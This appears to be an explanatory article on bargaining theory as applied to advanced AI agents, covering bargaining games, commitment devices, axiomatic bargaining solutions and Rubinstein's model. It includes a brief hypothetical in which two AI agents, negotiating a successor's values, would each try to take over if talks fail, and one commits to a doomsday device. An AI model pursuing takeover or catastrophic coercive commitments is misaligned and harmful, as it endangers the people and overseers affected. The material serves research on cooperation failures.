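# Bargaining between advanced AI agents over which outcome to pursue

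## What a bargaining problem is, and how it differs from a coordination problem

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from an agreement decide which agreement to make. A buyer and a seller may both prefer a sale to no sale but want different prices. Two governments may both prefer a treaty to an arms race, but each wants the treaty that limits its own army less. The parties all want some agreement but have opposing interests over which one, and they can lose the entire gain by arguing over how to divide it.

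Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) follows the economist Thomas Schelling in using "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. Its examples include litigation, algorithmic trading and diplomacy between national AI projects. DiGiovanni writes for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that aims to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a more everyday example, in which two companies separately train AI agents to negotiate for them and the agents first meet after deployment.

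### Four small games

Game theory reduces such situations to players, choices and payoffs. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. In the tables below, Alice picks a row and Bob picks a column at the same time, and each cell gives her payoff and then his. The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs used here come from *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer.

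| Prisoner's Dilemma | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Alice defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She does better by defecting either way, and Bob faces the same payoffs. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

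A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise her own payoff by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. An outcome is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and also the only outcome that is not efficient.

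Stastny and colleagues compare two other games. In the pure coordination game, Alice and Bob want to attend a concert together and don't care which one.

| Pure coordination | Bob: Bach | Bob: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Bach | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a phone, Alice and Bob may go to different concerts even though they want to go together. One message would solve this, because whoever receives the message "Bach" has no reason to object. The game called Bach or Stravinsky differs only in that Alice prefers Bach and Bob prefers Stravinsky.

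| Bach or Stravinsky | Bob: Bach | Bob: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Alice: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both concerts are equilibria and both are efficient, so no incentive to defect leads the players to a bad outcome. But if one player proposes Bach, the other may now insist on Stravinsky. If each holds out for their favourite, both get nothing, even though each choice would have made sense if the other player had agreed to it. The game also has a third equilibrium, in which each player randomises and goes to their favourite with probability 3/5. They then meet only 48% of the time and expect a payoff of 1.2 each, which is less than the 2 either would get by giving in.

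Chicken adds a temptation. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. With some illustrative numbers:

| Chicken | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Alice dares | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Every outcome except the crash is efficient. The even-handed one, where both swerve, is not an equilibrium, because a driver who knows the other will swerve does better by daring. With these payoffs, Alice does better in expectation by daring whenever she thinks the chance that Bob dares is below one half. Bob may think the same about her, in which case both dare and they crash.

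The disagreement point is what each player gets if they reach no agreement, such as an evening apart in the concert game, the crash in Chicken, or mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It need not be zero, and it limits which deals are acceptable, because no player will agree to less than she would get without a deal. In DiGiovanni's model, the agents reach it when they lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% of a resource for one and 70% for the other. Each then takes an outside option, which might be leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

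A bargaining problem is a situation with several Pareto-optimal outcomes that the agents rank differently, and in which every agent loses if they fail to agree on one. The games Bach or Stravinsky and Chicken are both examples. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) gives negotiations over climate change, nuclear proliferation and military disputes as real-world examples.

### Problems posed by nature and problems posed by other agents

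In a coordination problem, by contrast, the agents agree on a better outcome and lack only the means of reaching it together. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls these collective action problems and says that they come from nature, whereas bargaining problems come from other agents.

His reason concerns what greater capability can solve. Two players stuck in mutual defection would both prefer mutual cooperation, but they can't commit to it or can't verify each other's commitments. Capable agents can build the tools to do this, and both want them built. In Chicken, the obstacle is a conflict over outcomes rather than a missing tool. Bob wants a different outcome from Alice, and he may be getting more capable as fast as she is. If she learns to predict him better, she may find an agreement faster, or she may find out how hard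 she can push.

DiGiovanni sees "no obvious guarantee" that greater capability will solve bargaining problems, though he doesn't claim that it cannot. He expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. His post challenges an inference made by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, that because the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a solution, the Ultimatum Game probably has one too. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split, and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. DiGiovanni objects that cooperation fails in the two games for different reasons, so a solution to one is poor evidence that the other has a solution.

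Authors define bargaining and coordination problems differently. Stastny and colleagues define a coordination problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that players can reach only by acting in concert. By that definition, a bargaining problem is a coordination problem in which the players' preferences conflict, and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is not a coordination problem because its only equilibrium is inefficient. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns 2018) groups the Prisoner's Dilemma with Chicken as models of social dilemmas, although DiGiovanni uses Chicken as the prototype of a bargaining problem. The claim that AI agents will "solve coordination" can therefore mean very different things, depending on the definition used.

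### What conditional cooperation solves

The claim that capable agents can deal with the Prisoner's Dilemma rests on having each player submit a computer program that plays for her and reads the other player's program before acting. For example, Alice might submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea through four separate works, by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988, Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004. The resulting kind of solution is now known by Tennenholtz's term, program equilibrium.

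Once Alice has submitted her program, Bob does best by submitting an identical one. The texts then match, both programs cooperate, and he gets 2. If he submits anything else, her program defects and he gets at most 1. The same reasoning applies to Alice, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The payoffs have not changed, but neither player can now defect against someone who cooperates, which is what made defecting attractive.

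In this form the device is brittle, because even a stray space in Bob's code would count as a difference. Conitzer's slides include a more robust version by Caspar Oesterheld. His program cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. The program simulating it then cooperates too, as does every program further up the chain. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program nearly always defects.

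The result doesn't depend on an unusual theory of rational choice. DiGiovanni points out that an agent that cares only about the causal effects of its actions can submit such a program, because the other side reads the code and reacts to it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) proves a related result, that mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium when agents can bind themselves. Credibility is the hard part, because each agent must show the other the code that will really run. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that advanced AI systems will manage this.

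Even so, the device only adds a good equilibrium without removing the bad one. If Bob submits a program that always defects, Alice can do no better than defect as well. Demski's *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* compares the new situation to the Stag Hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag together if they trust each other and otherwise settle for a rabbit each. The players still have to come to expect each other to hunt the stag, but none of them prefers the rabbit outcome.

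Alice and Bob can use the same device to choose a concert. Alice could submit a program that sends her to Bach if Bob's program is identical and keeps her home otherwise. If Bob submits the same program, they hear Bach together, and he cannot gain by changing his program alone. But the same program with Stravinsky in place of Bach works just as well if both submit it. If each submits the version for their own favourite concert, the programs differ and both stay home. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is clear what "I will if you are committed to the same" refers to, because there is one joint action that both would choose over mutual defection, whereas Alice and Bob disagree about which concert they should both commit to.

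A more flexible program doesn't get round this. Suppose Bob's program goes wherever Alice's program goes. He will have company for the evening, and Alice, who can read his code, has every reason to submit "Bach, whatever happens". If both programs wait to follow the other, nothing settles where they go. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes the same difficulty with numbers. Two AI agents could each commit to demand 60% of a resource unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. But each may reason that a visible readiness to back down invites a higher demand from the other side, and so keep the 60% unconditional. (That reasoning also gives each a motive to commit before the other does, the pressure that the literature calls a commitment race.)

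In Bach or Stravinsky, the players could toss a fair coin that both can see, which gives each of them 2.5 on average. Stastny and colleagues call this intuitively the most reasonable way to coordinate. It works well in a symmetric game if both players are willing to use it, but if Alice expects Bob to yield, she may refuse because she expects to get 3 without the coin. When the payoffs are lopsided, there are several defensible rules for choosing an outcome, and they lead to different ones.

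### How clean the distinction is

Three of the four cells in the Prisoner's Dilemma table above are Pareto-optimal, including (3, 0), since Alice loses a point if they move from there to (2, 2). Bob would never agree to (3, 0), because he can secure 1 by defecting, but he might agree to something between (3, 0) and (2, 2).

Demski works through such a deal. Alice and Bob play many rounds. Bob cooperates every time, and Alice cooperates two times in three, so she averages 2⅓ per round and he averages 1⅓. Alice enforces the arrangement with a grim trigger, a threat to defect forever after the first breach. The deal favors Alice, but Bob still does better than the 1 per round he would get from mutual defection.

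Repeating a game can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose both players use grim triggers to enforce full cooperation, and each values a round at some fraction δ of the round before it. Cooperating forever is worth 2/(1 − δ), while defecting once and then being punished is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is worth at least as much whenever δ is at least ½, so the players need only moderate patience. But the same threats can also sustain many other arrangements. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, says that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs that give each of them more than they could guarantee themselves alone. Some of those arrangements favour Alice, some favour Bob, and some are bad for both. In what Demski calls mutual blackmail, each player almost never cooperates, but sticks to the arrangement because deviating would end even the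 other's rare cooperation. And if Alice and Bob set their triggers to enforce different arrangements, they set off each other's triggers and both defect forever.

DiGiovanni concedes in a footnote that even a Prisoner's Dilemma without repetition can be a bargaining problem if the players can randomise jointly. A shared lottery between (2, 2) and (3, 0) at even odds gives Alice 2.5 and Bob 1, which is his disagreement payoff. If the odds favour (2, 2) more than that, both players do better than under mutual defection. Alice therefore has a range of efficient deals to hold out for, and Bob has a matching range of lotteries between (2, 2) and (0, 3).

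The tools that solve the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma also make lopsided deals enforceable, which gives agents something to bargain over and makes it harder to sort situations into two categories. Agents that cannot bind themselves simply defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so they have nothing to bargain over. The even split at (2, 2) stands out in the textbook table, which makes the bargaining problem less severe. Demski replies that real games are rarely so symmetric, so what counts as fair in them is less obvious.

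Demski concludes that "most collective action problems are bargaining problems". One reader of the essay checked this against five supposed Prisoner's Dilemmas from Wikipedia and judged that four of them, including climate negotiations and the Cold War arms race, fit Demski's description better. The exception was advertising by rival firms, partly because the law limits what rivals may say to each other. This is one person's judgement of five cases, so it only makes the claim plausible.

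Political science had reached a similar view earlier. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that there are always many ways to arrange an arms, trade or environmental treaty, so states must first bargain over which one to have and then solve the problem of enforcing it. His model has two linked phases. In the first, states bargain over a deal; in the second, they carry it out in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. (Fearon compares the bargaining phase to "coordination games", which is one more reason to watch the vocabulary.)

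DiGiovanni's distinction still holds, but it works better for separating two parts of one situation than for sorting situations into two kinds. Most serious negotiations have an enforcement part, where the parties want the same thing and need a way to achieve it, and a bargaining part, where they want different things. Progress on enforcement doesn't necessarily help with bargaining, and it can widen the range of outcomes the parties have to bargain over.

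### Two cases for AI agents

DiGiovanni lists compute, the processing power on which AI systems train and run, among the things that AI agents might bargain over. Two agents acting for different owners might, for example, share a large data centre. Both lose if each secretly runs more jobs than the machines can handle. Metering, audits and automatic quotas would deal with that, and better engineering makes all three cheaper. But these measures don't settle how large each quota should be. If one agent insists on 50% of the capacity and the other on 70%, their demands add up to 120%, and better metering can't make them compatible.

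The same list includes the contents of a jointly trained successor's model spec, the document that sets out how an AI system should behave. The stakes are higher there because the successor may make many decisions for both parties. DiGiovanni's research agenda describes two agents negotiating over the values to instil in a successor. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over. They submit programs to a central server at the same time. One program demands a 50% share of the successor's values no matter what, while the other demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if refused. Because the demands are incompatible, the device goes off.

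DiGiovanni chose those two programs to produce a disaster, so the example isn't evidence of how often capable agents would write similar ones. It does show that an agent can ask for no more than an equal share and still end up in the worst outcome, and that the ability to make binding commitments isn't enough to prevent this, since both agents have it. Capability also includes predicting the other side, reasoning about what it will accept, and verifying what it has promised. Would more of these skills lead the two agents to compatible demands, or only change which of them wins and how they fail?

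## Rules for choosing among efficient outcomes, and why they disagree

Two agents will make compatible demands if they agree on the facts and work out their shares by the same rule. For example, if both believe that a deal should leave each of them equally far above what they would get without one, each can do the calculation alone, and their demands will add up to 100%. Game theorists call such a rule a bargaining solution. It takes the set of possible agreements and the disagreement point, which is what each agent would get without a deal, and picks one agreement. Several rules have good arguments behind them, but they often pick different agreements.

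### Nash's rule

The mathematician John Nash began this line of work with *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which imagines two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. Nash described their situation only by the pairs of payoffs, or utilities, that they could reach. The set includes the payoffs from lotteries between agreements, which makes it convex, meaning that if two pairs are within reach, so is every point on the straight line between them. Two negotiations with the same possible payoffs therefore get the same answer, even if one concerns tariffs and the other a divorce. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes this as a point of criticism.

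Nash listed properties that a reasonable solution should have, called axioms, and asked which rules satisfy all of them, rather than arguing for a particular split. Kıbrıs's version has four axioms.

- Pareto optimality: the rule always picks an efficient agreement.
- Symmetry: if the set of possible payoffs looks the same from both sides, the two agents get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: measuring one agent's utility in different units doesn't change the agreement.
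- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still possible, the choice stays the same.

Nash proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four. It picks the agreement with the largest product of gains,

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where u_A and u_B are the two agents' utilities from the agreement and d_A and d_B are their utilities at the disagreement point.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing the capacity of a data centre. Alice gets a share x, which she values at 4x. Bob gets the rest and values it at √(1 − x). Both get zero if they fail to agree. The product of their gains, 4x√(1 − x), peaks at x = 2/3, where Alice gets 66.7% of the capacity and Bob gets 33.3%.

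Bob gets less than half because he is more averse to risk. He would accept a guaranteed quarter of the capacity instead of a coin toss for all of it, while Alice would want a guaranteed half. Kıbrıs reports that Nash's rule always favours an agent whose opponent becomes more risk-averse. This is plausible as a forecast of hard bargaining, since Bob is more afraid of ending up with nothing. It is harder to defend as an arbitrator's award, because Bob's fear of losing seems a poor reason to give him less. Nash meant his rule as a forecast, but authors have since interpreted bargaining rules both as forecasts and as guides for arbitrators.

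The data centre example illustrates the proof. We divide Alice's utility by 8/3 and Bob's by 1/√3, so that the agreement at x = 2/3 is worth 1 to each of them. By scale invariance, this doesn't change which agreement is chosen. No possible agreement then gives the pair more than 2 in total, so we can enclose the real set of payoffs in a larger, symmetric set whose upper edge is the line where the payoffs total 2. In the larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1). The real set also contains (1, 1), so by contraction independence it is the answer there too. The same steps work for any convex set.

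### Three other rules

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed four axioms of their own, which also lead to a single rule. It starts from each agent's aspiration, the most that the agent could get from any deal the other would still accept. Write these as a_A and a_B. The rule picks the efficient agreement at which both agents get the same fraction of their best possible gain:

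(u_A − d_A)/(a_A − d_A) = (u_B − d_B)/(a_B − d_B).

In the data centre, the aspirations are 4 for Alice and 1 for Bob, so the condition becomes x = √(1 − x). Alice gets 61.8% of the capacity, and each agent gets 61.8% of its aspiration.

Critics of Nash's rule object to its contraction independence axiom. Suppose a regulator limits Alice to 70% of the capacity. Nash's rule still gives her 66.7%. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, her share falls from 61.8% to 49.7% because her aspiration falls. Nash defended the axiom by arguing that if two people think an agreement fair when they have many options, they should be willing to rule out some of the options they weren't going to use. But the lost options may all have been good for one side, which looks like a reason to adjust the deal. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, traces this criticism to Luce and Raiffa in 1957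 and notes that Nash himself had expressed misgivings in 1953. Thomson prefers "contraction independence" to the axiom's older name, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", because calling the lost options irrelevant assumes the point in dispute.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity, which requires that an agent not end up worse off when new options appear and the other agent's best possible payoff stays the same. Nash's rule can fail this test. Suppose Alice and Bob can reach the payoffs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), or any lottery between them, and get zero without a deal. Nash's rule picks (0.75, 0.75). Now add the option (1, 0.7). The best possible payoff for each is still 1, and for any given payoff to Alice, Bob can get at least as much as before. Yet Nash's rule moves to (1, 0.7), and Bob loses 0.05. The Kalai-Smorodinsky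 rule gives each of them about 0.77, so both gain.

The egalitarian rule comes from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). It maximises the smaller of the two gains, min(u_A − d_A, u_B − d_B), which usually means making them equal. In the data centre this requires 4x = √(1 − x), so Alice gets 22.1% of the capacity and each agent gets a utility of 0.88. Alice needs less capacity because she gets more utility from each machine. The rule satisfies a stronger kind of monotonicity, under which no agent loses when the set of possible payoffs grows. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule doesn't satisfy this, since lifting the 70% limit on Alice would cut Bob's share from 50.3% to 38.2%. However, the egalitarian rule is not scale invariant. In some problems it also selects an outcome where one agent could still gain without the other losing, so it satisfies only weak Pareto optimality.

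The utilitarian rule maximises the sum u_A + u_B. Alice gets 98.4% of the capacity, because moving machines from Bob to Alice raises the sum until he has only 1/64 of the total, which gives him a utility of 0.125. The rule does not depend on the disagreement point, so it can select deals that one side would refuse. If Bob could get a utility of 0.2 by renting machines elsewhere, the rule would still give him 0.125, and he would reject the deal.

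An example from Nash's paper shows that maximizing the sum of the gains and maximizing their product can lead to different agreements. Bill and Jack barter small goods, and the agreement with the largest product gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. In that agreement, Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56.

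The table combines results from Kıbrıs and Stastny and colleagues.

| | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | yes | yes | weaker form | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no | no |
| Contraction independence | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Individual monotonicity | no | yes | yes | no |
| No agent does worse than without a deal | yes | yes | yes | no |

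Suppose Alice claims her share under Nash's rule and Bob claims his under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. She demands 66.7% and he demands 38.2%, for a total of 104.9%. If both have locked in their demands, both get nothing. People five points apart would usually keep talking, so the small gap matters only because neither agent can change its demand. If they swap rules, Alice claims 61.8% and Bob claims 33.3%, so both demands can be met and 4.9% of the capacity goes unused. The total is highest, at 176.3%, when Alice uses the utilitarian rule and Bob uses the egalitarian rule.

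### Whether utilities can be compared

The factor of 4 in Alice's utility changes the outcome under only two of the four rules. Here is Alice's share of the capacity when her utility is 4x, x or x/2 and Bob's stays the same.

| Rule | 4x | x | x/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Egalitarian | 22.1% | 61.8% | 82.8% |
| Utilitarian | 98.4% | 75.0% | 0% |

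The middle column matches an example in Kıbrıs, where the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff. Moving to either side of it changes the egalitarian and utilitarian answers in opposite directions. Alice would benefit from exaggerating how much she values capacity if the rule is utilitarian, and from understating it if the rule is egalitarian.

The case against using such numbers is that a utility function of the kind Nash used only summarises a person's choices between lotteries. If Alice is indifferent between 60% of the capacity and a 60% chance of all of it, then 4x describes her choices correctly, and so do x and x/2. None of her choices could show which is right. The same is true of an AI agent that maximises a reward, since multiplying every reward by four leaves its best policy unchanged. On this view, if a rule gives Alice anything from nothing to 98.4% depending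 on an arbitrary constant, the variation doesn't reflect any fact about her.

However, people do compare how much things matter to different people, and often think it unfair not to. If Alice needed the machines to run a hospital and Bob wanted them for a game, most people would consider that difference when dividing them. A scale-invariant rule cannot. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes this as a split at the core of bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules treat utilities as numbers without meaning in themselves, while the egalitarian and utilitarian rules give them a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay. Willingness to pay can be measured, but it also depends on how much money each side has.

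Accepting utility comparisons doesn't settle which rule to use. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, distinguishes comparisons that aim at efficiency (the largest total) from those that aim at sharing the gain equitably. The table shows that these aims conflict at most scales. In the data centre, they agree at one scale, where Alice's utility is about 0.87x. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules then both give her 66.7%, the same share as Nash's rule.

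The same problem arises in moral philosophy. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, and treat the theories as if they were bargaining over what she should do. Nash's rule is attractive because it needs no common unit for how much is at stake according to each theory. But they tentatively conclude that the bargaining approach does worse overall than at least one version of maximising expected moral value, which does need such a unit.

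One could try to repair the utilitarian rule by first rescaling each agent's utility so that their best possible gain is 1. Alice's utility then becomes x, whatever constant she started with, and maximizing the sum gives her 75%, a fifth answer in addition to the four above. The repaired rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. By Nash's theorem, only Nash's rule satisfies these three properties and contraction independence, so the repaired rule must violate the last.

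### Normative disagreement

Stastny and colleagues use a smaller game to show the same conflict. It is a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky.

| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Bob: Bach | Bob: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach has the higher total payoff, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky has the higher minimum, 2 against 1. The product of the two players' payoffs is 4 at either concert, but a shared coin toss gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5, which no other lottery between the concerts exceeds. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also selects the coin toss here, because it gives each player 75% of their highest possible payoff. In the symmetric version of the game, all four rules select the coin toss, so the choice of rule didn't matter there.

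Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when separately trained agents follow inconsistent rules of this kind. It can happen even when neither agent is selfish. Suppose Alice's developer trained her agent to maximise the total payoff and Bob's developer trained his to maximise the minimum. Her agent goes to Bach, his goes to Stravinsky, and both get zero. If the rules are swapped, Alice's agent goes to Stravinsky, which Bob prefers, and Bob's goes to Bach, which Alice prefers. Both still get zero, although each agent followed a rule that favours the other side. In their experiments, trained agents played this game repeatedly, and those with different rules did much worse together than those with the same rule.

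Shared principles can still rule out some efficient outcomes. In another of their examples, the players can settle on payoffs of (15, 10) or (1, 11). Both outcomes are efficient, but (1, 11) has a lower total and a lower minimum, and no rule that treats the players impartially would choose it. Agents can therefore reject a demand for (1, 11) as unreasonable, but they may still disagree when each demand is supported by a principle.

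### Owners who disagree about the facts

All of this assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Stastny and colleagues point out that reasonable agents can also differ over which beliefs to act on. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what efficiency requires when two parties with different beliefs jointly own one AI system. The owners choose in advance a policy that determines what the system will do after every possible series of observations. Each owner judges a policy by their own beliefs.

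An obvious design would give each owner's utility a fixed weight and maximise the weighted sum. Critch proves that this is wasteful when the owners' beliefs differ. Under an efficient policy, each owner's weight changes as observations come in:

current weight ∝ starting weight × probability that the owner's beliefs gave to the observations so far.

Suppose the owners start with equal weights, and the machine observes something to which Alice's beliefs gave a probability of 0.8 and Bob's gave 0.4. The new weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.4, or 2 to 1. If the same thing happens again, the ratio becomes 4 to 1. The weights shift only when the owners' predictions differ, so they would have stayed equal if both had given it a probability of 0.8. The calculation looks like Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but here it changes how much weight the machine gives to each owner's interests.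 The machine also uses each owner's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that owner.

Under the shifting weights, good forecasting earns a person more of what she wants, which Critch explains as a bet. A robot must divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob, who each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this, but no robot with fixed weights would do it. A robot with shifting weights does, because once the cake looks red, Alice's weight is nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1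 × 20 = 20.

Each owner expects 27 from the bet only because they disagree about the chance of red, and they can't both be right. If the true chance is one half, the bet is worth 15 to each of them, which is less than the 20 they would get from splitting. No single estimate of the chance makes the bet better than the split for both. Critch assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. Without that assumption, an owner who learned that the other was eager to bet would have a reason to reconsider.

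The theorem also leaves the starting weights open. Critch notes that a policy that serves only one owner is efficient too, so the owners still have to bargain over these weights, and the four rules still give different answers. He adds that owners may misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. An owner who forecasts better than the other gains influence over the machine, but if both improve until their forecasts match, the weights stop changing and the owners only have to settle how to set them at the start.

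### What axioms can and cannot settle

The axioms show which principles conflict. Among the rules that satisfy symmetry, scale invariance and the weaker form of Pareto optimality, Nash's is the only one with contraction independence, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is the only monotonic one (Rachmilevitch, *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*). No rule satisfies all five of these axioms, so neither more searching nor more intelligence will find one. Someone choosing a rule can instead decide which axiom matters least in the case at hand. Kıbrıs similarly says that different applications may call for different axioms.

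A proof that one rule follows from certain axioms doesn't show that any agent will use the rule. To address this gap, Nash began what is now called the Nash program in 1953. *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020) describes it as an attempt to bridge the axiomatic and strategic halves of game theory. Nash's own attempt was a game in which two players state their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, the players probably get nothing, but there is some chance that they get what they asked for anyway. Kıbrıs reports that as this chance shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium approaches Nash's solution.

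Other procedures lead to other outcomes. The economist Hervé Moulin designed one whose equilibrium is the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome, and Eric van Damme designed one in which the players announce rules instead of demands and both end up announcing Nash's. Each result applies only once agents are following that procedure. Two agents from separate companies may have no procedure in common, and then the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If Alice and Bob submit binding demands and get nothing whenever these total more than 100%, every efficient split is an equilibrium. Alice's best demand is 61.8% if she is certain that Bob will demand 38.2%, and 66.7% if she is certain that he will demand 33.3%.

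## Private information, patience and outside options

Game theorists call this procedure of submitting binding demands the Nash demand game. It has an equilibrium for every efficient split, but also some very wasteful ones. If Alice and Bob both demand everything, neither gains by asking for less, because the other's demand leaves nothing. In another wasteful equilibrium, each demands 90% with probability 8/9 and 10% otherwise, so their demands are incompatible 79% of the time. A demand for 10% always succeeds and a demand for 90% succeeds one time in nine, so both are worth 10% on average, and no other demand does better.

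Better reasoning doesn't get the players out of a wasteful equilibrium, since each is already making the best reply to the other. If Alice can predict Bob's demand, she can avoid a clash by asking for exactly the rest. But if Bob knows she can predict it, he has a reason to demand 90%.

### Patience

In Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), Alice proposes a division of a pie, and Bob either accepts it or refuses and makes his own proposal. They keep taking turns, with no limit on the number of rounds, and both lose by waiting. In one version, each player has a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a share keeps if it arrives one round later. Suppose this is 0.95 for Alice and 0.90 for Bob, so that a one-round delay takes away 5% of the value of Alice's share and 10% of the value of Bob's.

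Let x be the share Alice keeps when she proposes, and y the share Bob keeps when he does. Alice only has to offer Bob what waiting a round would be worth to him, and the same goes for Bob's offer to her:

1 − x = 0.90y and 1 − y = 0.95x.

The solution is x = 0.690 and y = 0.345. Alice proposes first and gets 69%, and Bob immediately accepts the remaining 31%. In general, the first proposer gets (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A δ_B), where δ_A and δ_B are the discount factors of the first proposer and the other player.

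Bob could threaten to refuse anything below half. But if Alice ignored the threat and he carried it out, he could expect only 34.5% in the next round, which is worth 31% to him now. A perfect equilibrium requires each player's strategy to be a best reply from every point in the negotiation onwards, so it excludes threats that a player wouldn't want to carry out. The Nash demand game has no later round in which to test a threat, which is why so many splits are equilibria there.

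In this model, capability helps an agent by reducing how much it loses from delay. If Bob finds other work to do while he negotiates and his discount factor rises to 0.95, Alice's share falls from 69% to 51%. If it rises to 0.99, she gets 17%. The players still agree in the first round and divide the same total, so Bob's improvement only moves value from Alice to him. Faster communication doesn't remove the advantage of patience. If they could exchange offers almost instantly, and Bob had his original discount factor, Alice would get 67% whoever made the first offer, because Bob would still lose about twice as much as she would from each hour of delay.

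The effect is more extreme when each player loses a fixed amount every round. Rubinstein proves that the first proposer gets the whole pie if they lose less per round than the other player. For example, if Alice proposes first and loses 1% of the pie each round while Bob loses 2%, she gets all of it.

These results assume that nothing else happens while the players talk. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), the players also play another game in every period without an agreement, as two firms might continue a price war while negotiating. If the players are patient enough, there can again be many equilibria, and in some of them fully informed and rational players delay agreement. The length of the delay depends on the payoffs of the other game and not on the players' discount factors, so making them even more patient wouldn't shorten it.

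### Outside options

Suppose Bob can refuse an offer and then take a deal elsewhere. If that deal is worth 20% of the pie, Alice can still offer him 31%, because he wouldn't leave for a smaller share. If it is worth 40%, she has to offer 40%. Under Nash's rule, even the 20% deal can raise Bob's share. The rule gives each player half when both value a share in proportion to its size and would get nothing without an agreement. If the 20% deal counts as Bob's disagreement payoff, his share rises to 60%.

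The procedure therefore determines whether a better alternative helps Bob. Under either procedure, he can gain from an alternative he never uses, and Alice loses the same amount. If he spent resources building it, the two together are worse off than before.

### Values that only one side knows

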